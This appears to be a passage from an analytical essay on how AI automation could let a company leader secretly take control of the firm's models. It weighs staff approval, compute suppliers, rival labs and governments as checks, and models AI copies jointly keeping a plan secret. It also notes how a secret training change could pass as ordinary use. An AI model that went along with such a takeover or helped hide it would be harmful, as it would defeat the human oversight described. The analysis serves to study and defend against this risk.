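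The companies' spending suggests that they are far from ready to do without staff. Meta would hardly have offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars if it thought AI could replace them within months. But pay is an imperfect guide to how much a company needs someone. A company may hire a researcher partly to keep her away from a rival. Much of the wealth of Anthropic's staff comes from options they received when the company was worth far less, so an employee can have $90 million of shares and no longer be essential.

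How much work AI does is a poor measure of how much a leader depends on people. At a company where AI does 95% of the work, two employees might have to approve every change to whose instructions the main model follows. A chief executive who wanted to change this secretly would still need both of them to cooperate. If AI did only half the work at another company but nobody checked such changes, its chief executive would need fewer helpers despite employing more people.

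Staff approval is a weak check if the staff don't understand what they are approving. As AI does more of the research, the remaining staff may have to rely on AI to explain it. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models, which suggests that even a large staff may not notice a problem in time.

### What would still stand in a leader's way

Even a chief executive without any staff would depend on outsiders for computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on it. Suppliers who saw something alarming could cut the company off, but a secret change to a model's training might look like ordinary use. Suppliers would also lose a lot of money if the customer failed, which gives them a reason to accept an innocent explanation.

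Rival companies may be a stronger check. If several have systems of similar ability, one can examine another's models, defend against its attacks and advise the government. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater when a single project is far ahead, but still serious with several. Each chief executive could gain too much power over their own company, and a rival can't audit systems it has never seen. At the time of Forethought's report, American companies did not have to tell the public what their unreleased models could do.

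A person who controlled only a company's AI would still have to deal with the government's police, courts and army. Forethought's most worrying examples therefore mostly involve AI that governments and armies already rely on, or a company that has built up its own military power. Both are much further off than a chief executive secretly gaining control of his own company's model.

One objection is that AI systems might also refuse to help, or might report the person who asked. If companies trained them well enough, a leader who replaced his staff with AI would still have reluctant helpers.

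But copies of the same model are unlikely to decide independently. If a model has a 90% chance of going along with a plan, and every copy makes the same decision, there is a 90% chance that 20 copies all keep the plan secret. For 20 people who decide independently with the same odds, the chance is 12%. Using models from several companies would restore some of that independence. It would also help if the leader could not change a model's training alone, because otherwise he could retrain any model that refused. The company cannot use pay to make a model more likely to refuse, since the model has no shares to lose.

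### The same shares with less effect

Staff equity can therefore become a weaker restraint on leaders even if no contract changes. In 2029 the researcher might have the same $90 million of shares on the same terms as in 2026, and be just as afraid of losing them. That fear would still keep her from joining a plot, but her refusal would not stop the leader if he no longer needed her.

The leader's own shares would also restrain him less. The founder with a 58% threshold would not attempt a plan that 20 independent people had to keep secret. If AI could do their work and nothing else stood in his way, only his conscience would hold him back, even though he would have the same amount of money at stake.

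Automation could also help a board against a chief executive. If AI could have kept OpenAI running in November 2023, the staff's threat to resign would have given the directors much less reason to take Altman back. This would have helped the directors only if the systems obeyed the company's lawful instructions, whoever gave them. If the systems had obeyed Altman personally, dismissing him would have been even harder.

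Employees who expect AI to replace them should use their influence while they still have it. More shares would make them richer but would do little to restrain a leader who could soon manage without staff. They could instead demand that several people whom the chief executive cannot fire must all approve any change in whose instructions the company's models follow. If each approver independently had a 90% chance of approving an improper request, two would both approve it 81% of the time, but ten would all approve it only 35% of the time.
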